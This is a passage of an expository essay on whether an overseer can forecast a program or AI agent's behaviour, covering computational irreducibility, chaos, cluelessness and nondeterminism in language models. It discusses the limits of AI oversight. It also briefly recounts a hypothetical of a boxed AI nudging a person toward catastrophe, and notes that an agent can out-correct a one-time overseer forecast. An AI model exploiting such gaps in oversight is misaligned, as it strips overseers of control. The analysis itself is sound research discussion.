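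"Much less work" is vague, because the amount of work depends on the machine and better coding can make almost any program somewhat faster. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) proposes a precise version, which *Explaining Emergence* (2023) restates. Let f(n) be the state after n steps, and let T(n) be the time the fastest step-by-step program needs to produce f(1) through f(n). The process is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) has to go through roughly the same steps. For each earlier step i, the program must write down an intermediate result from which a fixed second program can recover f(i) in a time of the order of T(i)/i, the average time per step.

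Zwirn and Delahaye prove from this definition that no computation of the nth state can be faster than the simulation itself. They do not show that any particular automaton meets the definition. According to *Explaining Emergence*, there is still no rigorous proof even for favourite candidates such as Rule 110, an elementary rule that can imitate any computer given a suitable starting row. Such a proof would have to rule out every possible faster program, including ones nobody has thought of. Wolfram observes that nearly all the lower bounds of this kind that mathematicians have proved are weak and rest on facts such as the time needed to read the digits of n.

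No single definition of computational irreducibility has won general acceptance. In a 2021 talk, *Computational irreducibility and notions of simulation for Turing machines*, Krumm and Müller complained that the concept had no formal definition, although Zwirn and Delahaye had offered one ten years earlier. A universal machine can reproduce the output of any other machine from a description of it. Krumm and Müller conjectured that, for most machines, it can do this only by some form of step-by-step simulation. Textbook universal machines work this way, but Krumm and Müller were still looking for a rigorous statement of the conjecture that might be true.

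### Why no shortcut works for every program

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the first version of the *time hierarchy theorem* in 1965. It establishes that machines can settle more questions when they have more time. The theorem compares two time limits, f(n) and g(n), for inputs of length n, where a machine can compute g(n) within g(n) steps. If f(n) × log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n), then there is a yes-or-no question that some Turing machine always settles within g(n) steps, but that no Turing machine always settles within f(n) steps. For example, a Turing machine can settle some questions in about n³ steps that no Turing machine can always settle within n² steps.

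The proof adds a time limit to the halting argument, so the question becomes "does this machine halt within t steps?" Suppose that a program Q always answers this correctly in at most t/2 steps. We can then write a program E that does the opposite of Q's answer, just as the program D in the halting proof did the opposite of its predictor's. E measures the length n of the text it receives, sets t = 2^n, and uses Q to find out what happens within t steps.

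When E receives its own text, a yes from Q is wrong for the same reason as before. A no is also wrong, because E then stops as soon as it has the answer, after at most t/2 steps running Q and a few more on bookkeeping. E therefore halts within t steps, provided the bookkeeping fits into the remaining t/2. Adding meaningless characters to E's text ensures that it does, since each one doubles t and hardly lengthens the bookkeeping.

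So an overseer can't have a general-purpose tool that forecasts every program in half the time the program takes. As with the halting problem, this limit applies to a single method that must work for all programs. Particular programs can still have shortcuts, and Rule 90 has an enormous one. We can't learn from the theorem whether Rule 30, which nobody designed to defeat a forecaster, has one too.

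### Replacing blocks of cells by single cells

Someone who can't have the exact state early might settle for a summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this approach on all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a fixed table to replace each block with a single coarse cell, either black or white, though they sometimes used more colours. They then looked for a simpler rule that the coarse cells follow. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising had to give the same result as summarising first and then running the simpler rule for one step.

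They found a suitable table and rule for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for instance, makes a pattern that looks random. If we group its cells in threes and count a group as black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow Rule 128. Under Rule 128, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so any solid black stretch shrinks steadily from both ends. A forecaster can therefore predict how long the large black stretches in Rule 146 will last without working out the irregular detail around them.

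A summary can also throw away everything of interest. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, which can occur only in the starting row. If a block of five cells counts as black only when it is 01010, then every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step onward. The coarse rule is correct, but a forecaster learns from it only that 01010 will not appear. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) argues from numerical experiments that almost every cellular automaton has a summary once the blocks are large enough. But the argument relies heavily on patterns that never recur, so the summaries it guarantees may be as empty as the one for Rule 110.

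Their most useful example is probably Rule 184, a toy model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. Taking the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a coarse rule with three colours, which correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. This summary happens to keep what a traffic planner would want to know, but a forecaster can't count on that, because the original rule determines which summaries have a workable coarse rule. An overseer who wants to know whether a program will ever delete a certain file needs a summary that preserves that fact, and there may not be one that takes less computation than the full run.

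The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants that swap left with right, black with white, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect they failed because they lacked the computing power to search larger blocks, not because the 16 rules are special.

They also describe Rule 110 as proven to be irreducible because it can imitate any computer. In the 2006 paper they say they treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability, which is a different property from the one Zwirn and Delahaye defined. If a rule can imitate any computer, some questions about its behaviour over unlimited time cannot be answered by any general method. Wolfram cautions that this does not settle how much work it takes to find a particular result from a particular starting row. The Rule 110 example therefore shows that a rule with undecidable long-run behaviour can have a predictable, if dull, summary,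 but it leaves open whether anyone could forecast Rule 110 itself with less computation than running it takes.

### Running a copy in advance

Irreducibility limits how many of a program's steps a forecaster can skip, but the forecaster can still run those steps on a faster machine. Suppose a program will run for 30 days, and the overseer starts a copy at the same time on a machine ten times as fast. After one day, the copy has reached day 10 of the run, and the overseer has nine days to respond before the original gets there. An overseer without faster hardware can run a copy to completion before starting the program, which delays it by a month. The overseer doesn't need to understand how the program works to use either method.

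Running a program for longer takes more computation, sometimes disproportionately more. Doubling the number of steps in Rule 30 quadruples the work, because the pattern also gets wider. Wolfram's desktop computer produced the first 100,000 cells of the centre column in just under 0.4 seconds. If the time grows as the square of the number of cells, a billion cells would take the same machine about 15 months. More processors can share the work of updating a row, but each row is computed from the one before. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting the state of Rule 110 after t steps is "P-complete". This means that if a reasonable number of processors working in parallel could always do it in far fewer than t rounds, they could achieve the same for every problem that ordinary computers solve efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt.

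Copying has a second limitation, which no hardware can remove. A run can be copied exactly only if the program takes no input from outside. A program that answers messages or reads web pages will match its copy only if both receive the same inputs, and nobody has those inputs before the run. If the overseer records the inputs and replays them later, the copy can help explain what the program did, but it comes too late to forecast it. If the overseer makes up plausible inputs, the copy gives only one sample of the program's behaviour. Also, if the program has no fixed end, a copy can only ever have covered a finite part of the run.

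### Wolfram and Park on AI

In 2023 essays, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Wolfram applied irreducibility to AI. He argued that a system that makes full use of its computing power will behave in ways nobody can work out in advance, so no set of rules can prevent every unwelcome surprise. People could insist on systems simple enough to predict, but they would then lose much of what makes the systems useful.

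Such a trade-off is plausible, though Wolfram has not proved that it holds in general. Irreducible behaviour can still have limits. In Rule 30, black spreads by at most one cell per step, so an overseer can know without running the program that after a million steps every cell more than a million places from the start will be white. An overseer who only needs to know that a program stays within some boundary may be able to prove it, however irregular the behaviour inside the boundary is.

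In 2022, Peter Park, who came to the subject from research on biological and social systems, drew a more specific conclusion about *interpretability*, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. He argued that large networks resemble ecosystems and brains more than they resemble planets in orbit. Some ecologists believe that ecosystems are computationally irreducible, because they contain so many interacting parts and keep producing situations that no one could have listed beforehand. If the same is true of an advanced AI agent and its surroundings, the most efficient way to find out what the agent will do is to run it in those exact surroundings, and studying its internal parts will not provide a shortcut. Park would rely instead on simple measures, such as restricting what an agent can do, and on coarse models, such as those of game theory, though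 he accepts that the models' predictions would be limited in scope.

Park considers the reply that AI researchers have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every number in a network at any moment. He thinks this would speed up the work moderately but would not make the system any less irreducible. That is right if the system is irreducible, but Park infers that it is from an analogy with ecosystems, whose irreducibility is itself a conjecture. Appearances are also a poor guide, as Rules 30 and 90 show. The two rules differ by a single term, and one finds the shortcut in Rule 90 by examining the mechanism and noticing that certain contributions cancel. Interpretability researchers look for structure of that kind in networks. The search may fail, but researchers cannot assume irreducibility before they have looked.

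Much of interpretability also has a different purpose from forecasting a long run. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a network contains a part that detects when someone is testing it. Computing the network's response to a single input takes a fixed and manageable amount of arithmetic, so the researcher doesn't need a shortcut, and the difficulty is understanding what the arithmetic accomplishes. Park's argument applies more strongly to predicting from the network's numbers what an agent will have done after months in a changing environment. His own alternative also has trouble with that case, because the overseer can't reproduce the exact surroundings of an open run ahead of time.

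One reader replied that Park had understated the problem. The reader argued that chaotic dynamics amplify the noise in real ecosystems, whether of animals or machines, so no computer could simulate them faithfully from a scan of their parts. This objection is about the precision of the data, so if it is correct, even a forecaster with unlimited computing power would fail.

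## How far does chaos limit an overseer who knows every rule?

A system is *chaotic* if it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, yet states that start out almost identical move apart exponentially. The bounds matter because exponential separation alone does not make a system hard to forecast. Two savings accounts that earn the same interest drift apart exponentially, but they are easy to forecast because the gap between them stays the same fraction of the balance. In a chaotic system the gap grows until it is as large as the whole range of states the system can reach.

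### The prediction horizon

The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. An error of δ₀ at the start becomes an error of about δ₀e^(λt) after time t, as long as it is still small. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is good until time T, where

δ₀e^(λT) = Δ, so T = ln(Δ/δ₀) / λ.

When Δ is as large as the system's whole range, T is the *prediction horizon*, after which a forecast of the exact state is no better than a guess. Better measurement makes δ₀ smaller, but T grows only logarithmically with precision, so each tenfold gain in precision adds the same fixed amount of time.

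The orbits of the planets, which gave Laplace his best examples of foresight, are chaotic. Laskar found this in 1989 by following a simplified set of equations for the orbits over 200 million years, as he recounts in *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012). The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, was about 5 million years, and errors grow roughly tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes about 150 metres in 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately, to 15 millimetres, would delay this by only 30 million years. Delaying it to 200 million years from now would require a measurement accurate to 1.5 nanometres, less than the width of a strand of DNA.

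Forecasts of other features stay reliable for much longer. Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, each starting from a state compatible with the observations. In about 1 per cent of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In the rest, the planets kept orbiting much as they do now. *Surfing on the Edge* (2007) calls the Solar System practically stable, although nobody can predict where the planets will be in their orbits after a few Lyapunov times, or at most a few tens.

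That 1 per cent is sensitive to the model. General relativity makes Mercury's orbit turn by an extra 0.43 arcseconds a year, about a ten-thousandth of a degree. Without this effect, in a purely Newtonian model, Laskar puts the probability of a collision at 60 per cent. Most simulations also treat the Solar System as isolated. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added passing stars and found that they raise the odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable by 50 to 80 per cent. They also found about a 5 per cent chance of instability for Pluto, which had looked completely safe for 5 billion years. Mercury illustrates the warning from Frigg and colleagues that a slightly wrong model can make probabilities unreliable as well as single predictions.

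### The weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz encountered chaos while running a simplified model with 12 variables on a Royal McBee LGP-30 computer, according to Physics Today's *Chaos at Fifty*. He restarted one run from a printout that gave three decimal places, although the computer had been working with six. The new run followed the old one for a while and then diverged from it.

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, explained why sensitivity to small differences should be common. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to an earlier state. If nearby states stayed close together, the system would then follow its past course and repeat itself almost exactly. So, apart from behaviour that dies away with time, nearby states must separate in any bounded system that never settles into repetition. Because the weather does not seem to repeat itself,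 Lorenz concluded that no method can forecast it in the distant future "unless the present conditions are known exactly", but he could not say whether the distant future began in a few days or a few centuries.

In 1966, Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. Later models have changed that limit only slightly. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues calculated that cutting the error in the starting data to a tenth of today's level would extend forecasts in the middle latitudes by up to five days, to about 15 days.

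The atmosphere may be harder to forecast than the horizon formula implies. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large weather systems. If he was right, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, because the remaining errors are at smaller scales and grow faster. If successive improvements added four days, two days, one day and so on, halving each time, they could never add more than eight days in total.

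In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) dispute the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, a model trained on past weather, from 732 starting times in 2020. After each run they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and ran the model again. These adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

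Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and leave open whether forecasters could ever find such states in advance. The adjustments also seem to compensate partly for GraphCast's own faults, since the same starting states reduced a second model's error by at most 21 per cent. And GraphCast's grid points are about 110 kilometres apart, too far to represent the small eddies that worried Lorenz. The experiment is good evidence that large-scale weather is less sensitive than people thought, but it does not give forecasters the extra two weeks.

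### Pinball, prediction and control

A pinball's path becomes unpredictable within seconds. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2023, used the game to argue that chaos limits any intelligence, however great. He imagined a ball bouncing between three disks on a frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm and is at least L = 5 cm from the next. Two possible paths of the ball might run parallel, a tiny distance d apart.

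1. The two paths meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the directions of the surface differ by an angle of at least d/R.
2. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they reach the next disk, at least L away, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements, that is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. In 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows 5¹² ≈ 244 million times and reaches 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. The horizon formula, with λ = ln 5 per bounce and R as the tolerable error, gives about the same result, ln(0.02/10⁻¹⁰)/ln 5 ≈ 11.9 bounces. With a camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, the forecast would last about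 six bounces, so making the camera ten thousand times more accurate, to the width of an atom, would not quite double the length of the forecast.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit quantum mechanics sets on how precisely a pinball's position can be known. This seems too strict for something so heavy. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty principle would allow the position of an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second to be about ten million times more precise. No instrument comes near that, and the extra precision would add only ten bounces to the prediction, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and 5¹⁰ is about ten million.

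The calculation is about a ball that nobody touches. Heninger acknowledges that professional players catch the ball on the flippers and then aim for ramps where its motion is not chaotic. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that this concession defeats the argument. Skilled players can keep a ball in play for a very long time, so the 12-bounce limit does not cap anyone's score, human or otherwise. He thinks control can replace prediction. A player who could correct the ball's path after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead. If each correction brought the ball within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path, the error at the next disk would be about half a millimetre, and the player could correct it again.

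This kind of control can be very simple. Branwen's examples include a rigid pendulum that stays balanced upside down as long as its pivot vibrates fast enough, and the fast control systems that hold the turbulent plasma in an experimental fusion reactor.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) similarly argues that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their intervention daily as new errors grew. It also discusses a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. Chaos is a good objection to that plan, because the AI makes one small intervention and cannot correct what follows, but it is a much weaker objection when an agent can observe the results and respond.

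Another reply to Heninger is that if planning required long forecasts of chaotic systems, people could not plan either. Yet they farm, build bridges and win wars despite chaos, by looking for plans that don't depend on its unpredictable parts. A more capable agent could do this more successfully, and it would only need to do better than its rivals, who face the same chaos. To show that chaos protects people from such an agent, someone would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. AI Impacts does not claim this. It argues that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence in some tasks, and it doubts that people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence.

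If an overseer makes one forecast before the start and doesn't keep checking during the run, chaos may interfere with that forecast far more than with the agent's plan, because the agent can correct its course as it goes.

### No error to magnify

In a closed run the overseer knows the starting state to the last bit, so the starting error δ₀ is zero and the formula sets no prediction horizon. Lorenz made an exception for this case, where present conditions are known exactly. However chaotic the program's rule is, chaos does not prevent this overseer from predicting later states by computing them.

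The overseer has to use the same arithmetic as the program. Computers round most results, and adding a list of numbers in a different order can change the last digit. In a chaotic calculation, that difference is enough to make two runs diverge. Lorenz's restarted run went wrong for a similar reason, because he typed in a rounded version of numbers the machine had stored with more digits.

Rounding can also make a program easier to forecast than the mathematics behind it. Lorenz illustrated chaos with a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. A number below one half doubles, and a number above one half becomes twice its distance from 1. An error doubles at every step, and from almost every start the sequence never repeats. But if a program stores each number with 50 binary places, every number between 0 and 1 that it can store is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, at most 2⁵⁰. Each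 step halves the denominator, so within 49 steps the number reaches exactly one half, where Lorenz's rule gives no next value.

A mathematician who knew only the rule would expect the sequence to continue irregularly forever. An overseer who also knew how the program stores numbers could predict, without running it, that its output would become meaningless within 49 steps. With limited memory, any such calculation must eventually stop or repeat, but Lorenz noted that one can ignore this in practice if there are far more possible states than steps anyone will run.

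Chaos becomes a limit again when a program takes input. A program that trades on crop prices depends on the weather, and one that answers messages depends on the people who write them. AI Impacts gives a typical Lyapunov time of less than a second for chaos in networks of neurons. If this kind of chaos affects what people type, no one could forecast the exact wording of next month's messages, though much about them may still be predictable. Chaos also limits any forecast of the consequences of the program's outputs, because the world they affect is partly chaotic.

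### The logistic map

The *logistic map* is a toy model that ecologists use for a population with limited food. It is simple enough that one can calculate both which predictions chaos rules out and which remain possible. The population is a number x between 0 and 1, and each generation it changes to rx(1 − x), where r sets the growth rate. At r = 4 the map is chaotic. A population of 0.3 becomes 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.99434496.

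The exact value needs twice as many decimal places at every step. After 50 steps it would have about a million billion of them, so nobody could write it down in full, but a forecaster doesn't need them all. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so errors double at each step on average and the forecast loses about one binary digit, or bit, of precision per step. Someone who knows the start to 50 bits can forecast about 50 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely adds about ten more steps. If the overseer knows the start exactly, they can calculate the thousandth value correctly by carrying a little over a thousand bits through the calculation.

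This map also has a shortcut. If we write x as sin²(πθ/2), with θ between 0 and 1, then θ follows Lorenz's doubling rule. After n steps,

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿπθ₀/2).

A forecaster can use this formula to calculate any step directly, much as one can with Rule 90. So a chaotic process need not be computationally irreducible. But calculating the millionth step requires knowing θ₀ to about a million bits, and no measurement of a real population would be that precise.

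The formula for x also gives the long-run statistics. Lorenz's rule stretches each half of the interval over the whole of it, so evenly spread values of θ remain evenly spread after each step. From almost every start, θ spends equal shares of its time in intervals of equal length. The population x is above 0.9 when θ is above (2/π) × arcsin √0.9 ≈ 0.795, which happens 1 − 0.795 of the time, or about 20.5 per cent.

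The forecast remains good for a million or a billion steps, although the forecaster cannot say which steps will have high values. Many decisions don't require the exact sequence. An overseer who would object to even one value above 0.9, for example, can expect to see one soon.

There are exceptions. If the map starts at 0.75, it stays there forever and never rises above 0.9. A program that runs the map with rounded numbers will eventually enter a repeating cycle, which may have a different share of high values. In more complicated systems the statistics can change over time, and AI Impacts notes that they may change chaotically. To rely on long-run averages, an overseer needs a reason to think they will stay the same.

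### Consequences that nobody can trace

Philosophers have a related worry about actions in general, which is that people can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences. In 2000 James Lenman argued that this undermines consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Hitler. Ordinary acts can have equally large effects. A short conversation may delay a couple's evening, and so change which child they conceive and everything that child goes on to do. Lenman concluded that people are *clueless* about which acts have the best results.

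The usual reply is that untraceable effects cancel in expectation, since they are as likely to be good as bad. Suppose a decision has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and untraceable effects worth either plus or minus a million, with equal chances. Its expected value is still 1, although it will turn out badly about half the time. But if the chance of the bad outcome is even slightly higher, at 50.0001 per cent, the untraceable effects have an expected value of −2 and outweigh the benefit. Lenman doubted that ignorance alone justifies assuming equal chances. He also thought that so small a benefit would be a weak reason for choosing when so much else was at stake.

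In 2016, Hilary Greaves argued that an act's unforeseeable effects do cancel out in some cases, because the evidence is the same on both sides. For every story in which helping a stranger across the road leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which failing to help does. She called this *simple cluelessness*.

Chaos sometimes gives a better reason than ignorance for expecting the unforeseen effects of a choice to cancel. If one choice starts the logistic map at 0.3 and another starts it at 0.3001, the two sequences are nearly unrelated after about 15 steps. Although the choice still affects the value at each step, the best forecast is then the same for both sequences, a 20.5 per cent chance of a value above 0.9.

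This reasoning fails if the choice alters the rule instead of the starting state. At r = 3.2 the population settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80 and never goes above 0.9. Similarly, a small puff of air may change the date of a storm without making storms more common, while a steady increase in greenhouse gases changes the climate. The reasoning also fails if a choice can lead to an irreversible state, such as the extinction of a species.

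Greaves thought that many important decisions are harder than helping someone across the road. Paying for bed nets prevents deaths from malaria, but it also affects population size, economic growth and what governments do. There are specific reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others bad, and no obvious way to weigh them against each other. In these cases of *complex cluelessness*, the reasons on each side are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that the effects cancel.

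Later philosophers have disagreed about how much guidance is left. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that if the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities, people may be unable to say that a leading malaria charity does more good overall than one that grants wishes to sick children. In 2023, Christian Tarsney modelled a more hopeful possibility, in which later events keep wiping out the difference an act has made. If the chance of this is 1 per cent each year, less than 1 per cent of the expected effect remains after 500 years. He found that very distant effects could still outweigh nearer ones if the future is large enough, though this may depend on small chances of enormous value.

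An overseer deciding whether to start a program can use Greaves's distinction to separate effects that are safe to ignore from those that are not. The program's messages will change when people leave the house and whom they meet, but the overseer has no reason to expect the resulting chance events to be worse than those that would happen without the program. The overseer can't ignore the effects in the same way if the program makes flaws in software easier to find. That helps both the people who repair the flaws and the people who exploit them, and the balance between them could shift for years. A more precise forecast of individual events would do little to show which group will gain more.

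## Are language models that run on their own output chaotic?

A language model writes by running in a loop. The model scores every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A short piece of code, the sampler, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each output becomes part of the next input, much as each generation's population determines the next in the logistic map. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks. Its input also includes notes from earlier in the run, search results, error messages and the contents of files it has changed.

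The sampler converts scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the *temperature*. Suppose there are only two candidates and their scores are 4 apart. At T = 1 the sampler picks the weaker one about once in 56 draws, and at T = 0.5 about once in 3,000. At temperature zero it always takes the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*.

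### Where two runs begin to differ

Two runs of a language model from the same prompt may differ even when a developer removes random draws by setting the temperature to zero. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model that anyone can download. *The Unseen Variable* reports that the lab got 80 different texts. According to the lab, all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 giving the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

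These differences come from rounding, which depends on the order of the additions. A company that serves a model processes several requests together in a *batch*, whose size changes with traffic, and the software may add the numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The lab's post, which Willison (2025) quotes, argues that this is the main cause, and not, as many engineers had thought, that the parallel parts of a graphics chip may finish in a different order each time. When the lab substituted routines that keep the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

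The user therefore didn't know the traffic from other users, which is a missing input in the sense of the first section. Once the order of the arithmetic is fixed, a greedy run without tools is a closed run, and an overseer can repeat it exactly. The same is true of sampling at a higher temperature if the overseer also records the random draws.

An agent's tools can make small differences larger or smaller. Two slightly different search queries may return different pages, so the runs continue from different information. But a calculator returns the same number when the same calculation is written in two different ways.

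### From a rounding error to a different word

Most rounding errors have no visible effect, because the sampler picks whole tokens. Under greedy decoding, a small error changes the choice only when the top two candidates are almost tied. If the best candidate scores 12 and the next scores 9, the sampler still picks the first despite an error of 0.001, and the same text goes back into the model.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, observed this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They shifted the prompt's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, by a total distance of between 0.00025 and 0.0005, far too little to turn one word into another. They ran the model from both versions of the prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and compared the network's internal states token by token.

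About 90 per cent of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and became part of the input for every later token, and the runs separated quickly until the distance between them stopped growing.

The small difference survives in the meantime because the network's *attention* mechanism keeps drawing on the shifted prompt. Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting how far back attention could reach. When it reached only the current token, the runs never separated. With a very short reach, they separated almost at once. With a medium reach, they stayed together because identical new tokens pushed the shifted prompt out of reach. With a long reach, they separated, but later than with a very short one. An agent that regularly restarts from its own written notes should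 get some of the same protection, since each restart erases any difference that has not yet changed the notes.

These results show that real text generation is sensitive to tiny changes, at least in one small model. They are weaker evidence of chaos in the strict sense, which requires small differences to grow exponentially. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the distances, but the fits were generally poor. They also say the jumps prevented them from robustly estimating an overall Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states move apart.

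Whether language models are chaotic affects how much longer more precise arithmetic can keep two runs identical. Suppose that small differences do not build up from token to token, and that one step in 1,000 is close enough to a tie for rounding to decide it. Then half of all pairs of runs will have split after about 693 tokens, because 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5. Rounding errors a tenth as large would decide roughly a tenth as many steps, so the runs would stay together about ten times as long. In a chaotic system, the same improvement would only add a fixed amount of time. Measuring how the time to the first different token depends on the size of the initial shift would help show which description fits language models better.

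### The exponent that nobody has measured

In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (November 2026), Farid reviewed about 200 papers and wrote that one exponent "has not been measured for language models". This is the *finite-time* Lyapunov exponent of generation, which would measure how fast an early error grows over a set number of later tokens. Farid's claim covers only the calculations a model repeats for each token it generates, not those it repeats over the layers of the network while it scores one token or over the steps of training.

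His summary table nevertheless lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues. Both statements can be right, because people have seen nearby generations diverge but nobody has a reliable rate of divergence per token for ordinary text.

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) defines a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" and concludes that language models are chaotic. The researchers used a 40-layer model that they identify as Qwen2-14B. They changed one number in a layer's output, by 0.01 or by 1 per cent, and compared that change with the resulting change in the next layer's output. The disturbance mostly shrank in the shallow layers and mostly grew in the deep layers. This experiment doesn't measure whether a disturbance grows as a model runs on its own output.

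This measures sensitivity within the scoring of a single token. The network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so a disturbance can grow over at most 39 steps before the sampler picks a token. The pattern may also depend on the method. When Jaca and colleagues disturbed all the numbers for one token, the disturbance grew in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last ones, nearly the opposite pattern.

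Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5 per cent of the values in every layer's output to zero. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 per cent, which they took as sensitivity to initial conditions. But this intervention changes the model's computation at every layer and leaves its starting state alone, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the model is chaotic.

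They also defined an exponent for generation but did not report a value. It measures how much a change to the prompt's embeddings has grown after m tokens, as the initial change is made ever smaller. Under greedy decoding, a small enough change alters no token unless there is an exact tie. Without a tie, the two runs differ only by the original change, which has not grown, so the exponent is zero. This textbook exponent can therefore be zero even when runs are very sensitive to changes of a realistic size. Jaca and colleagues' alternative, the number of tokens until the first difference, seems a better measure for an overseer.

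### A loop without words

The jumps disappear if no single token is chosen at each step. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed back an average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If "is" has a probability of 0.66 and "it" 0.29, the next input lies somewhere between their embeddings and matches no actual word. The approach has some practical interest because Soft Thinking, a recent reasoning method, also feeds back such averages.

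Jones simplified the loop further by keeping the prompt fixed and replacing the single averaged embedding at every step, so the text never gets longer. He states that this is not ordinary generation. The simplification makes the model a smooth function from one list of numbers to the next, so the standard methods for studying chaotic systems apply. He studied fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and examined the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, most closely.

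How much one step of the loop stretches a small difference depends on three factors, which multiply together:

1. the network's own sensitivity, meaning how far its final internal state moves when its input moves;
2. the spread of the competing tokens' embeddings, which is large when several very different tokens have a fair chance;
3. 1/T, the inverse of the temperature.

At a very high temperature the third factor is tiny. Jones proves that the loop shrinks every distance once

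T > ¼ × D² × L,

where D is the greatest distance between any two tokens' embeddings and L is the network's greatest sensitivity. If every step brings all states closer together, they must all end up at the same place, so above this temperature the loop has a single fixed point that it reaches from any start.

The threshold is far above any useful temperature. In the smallest model, D is about 1.21 and the largest sensitivity Jones found was 154,000, which puts the threshold at about 56,000. Even at the lower sensitivities he found, it was at least 2,700. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, and the highest temperature at which he saw chaos without further intervention was only about 1.9. The guarantee also doesn't apply to ordinary text. At a temperature in the thousands, all tokens are almost equally likely, so their average hardly changes from step to step, but a sampler that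 picks one of them would produce unpredictable gibberish.

At very low temperatures one token usually gets almost all the probability, so the second factor vanishes and differences tend to shrink again. Without intervening in the network, Jones found chaos at intermediate temperatures, between about 0.63 and 1.9, mixed with ranges in which the loop repeated itself. When he added a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state, a technique called *steering*, the chaotic ranges widened and he could measure positive Lyapunov exponents in them.

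Even in this loop, irregular behaviour over a few hundred steps did not always last. Jones took 384 steered runs that looked chaotic and continued them for 100,000 steps. Of these, 319 never began to repeat, and the other 65 settled into repetition after 600 to 97,500 steps.

He also tested whether rounding matters more when the loop is chaotic. He ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice in high-precision arithmetic, changing only how he grouped them into batches. The two runs eventually differed in their most probable tokens for 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the repeating ones. When he kept the batch shapes fixed, every pair of runs was identical to the last bit. So in the continuous loop, chaos magnifies rounding errors roughly as the theory predicts. In bfloat16, a much coarser number format, almost all pairs, including those from repeating loops, separated within one or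 two steps.

### Different words, same answer

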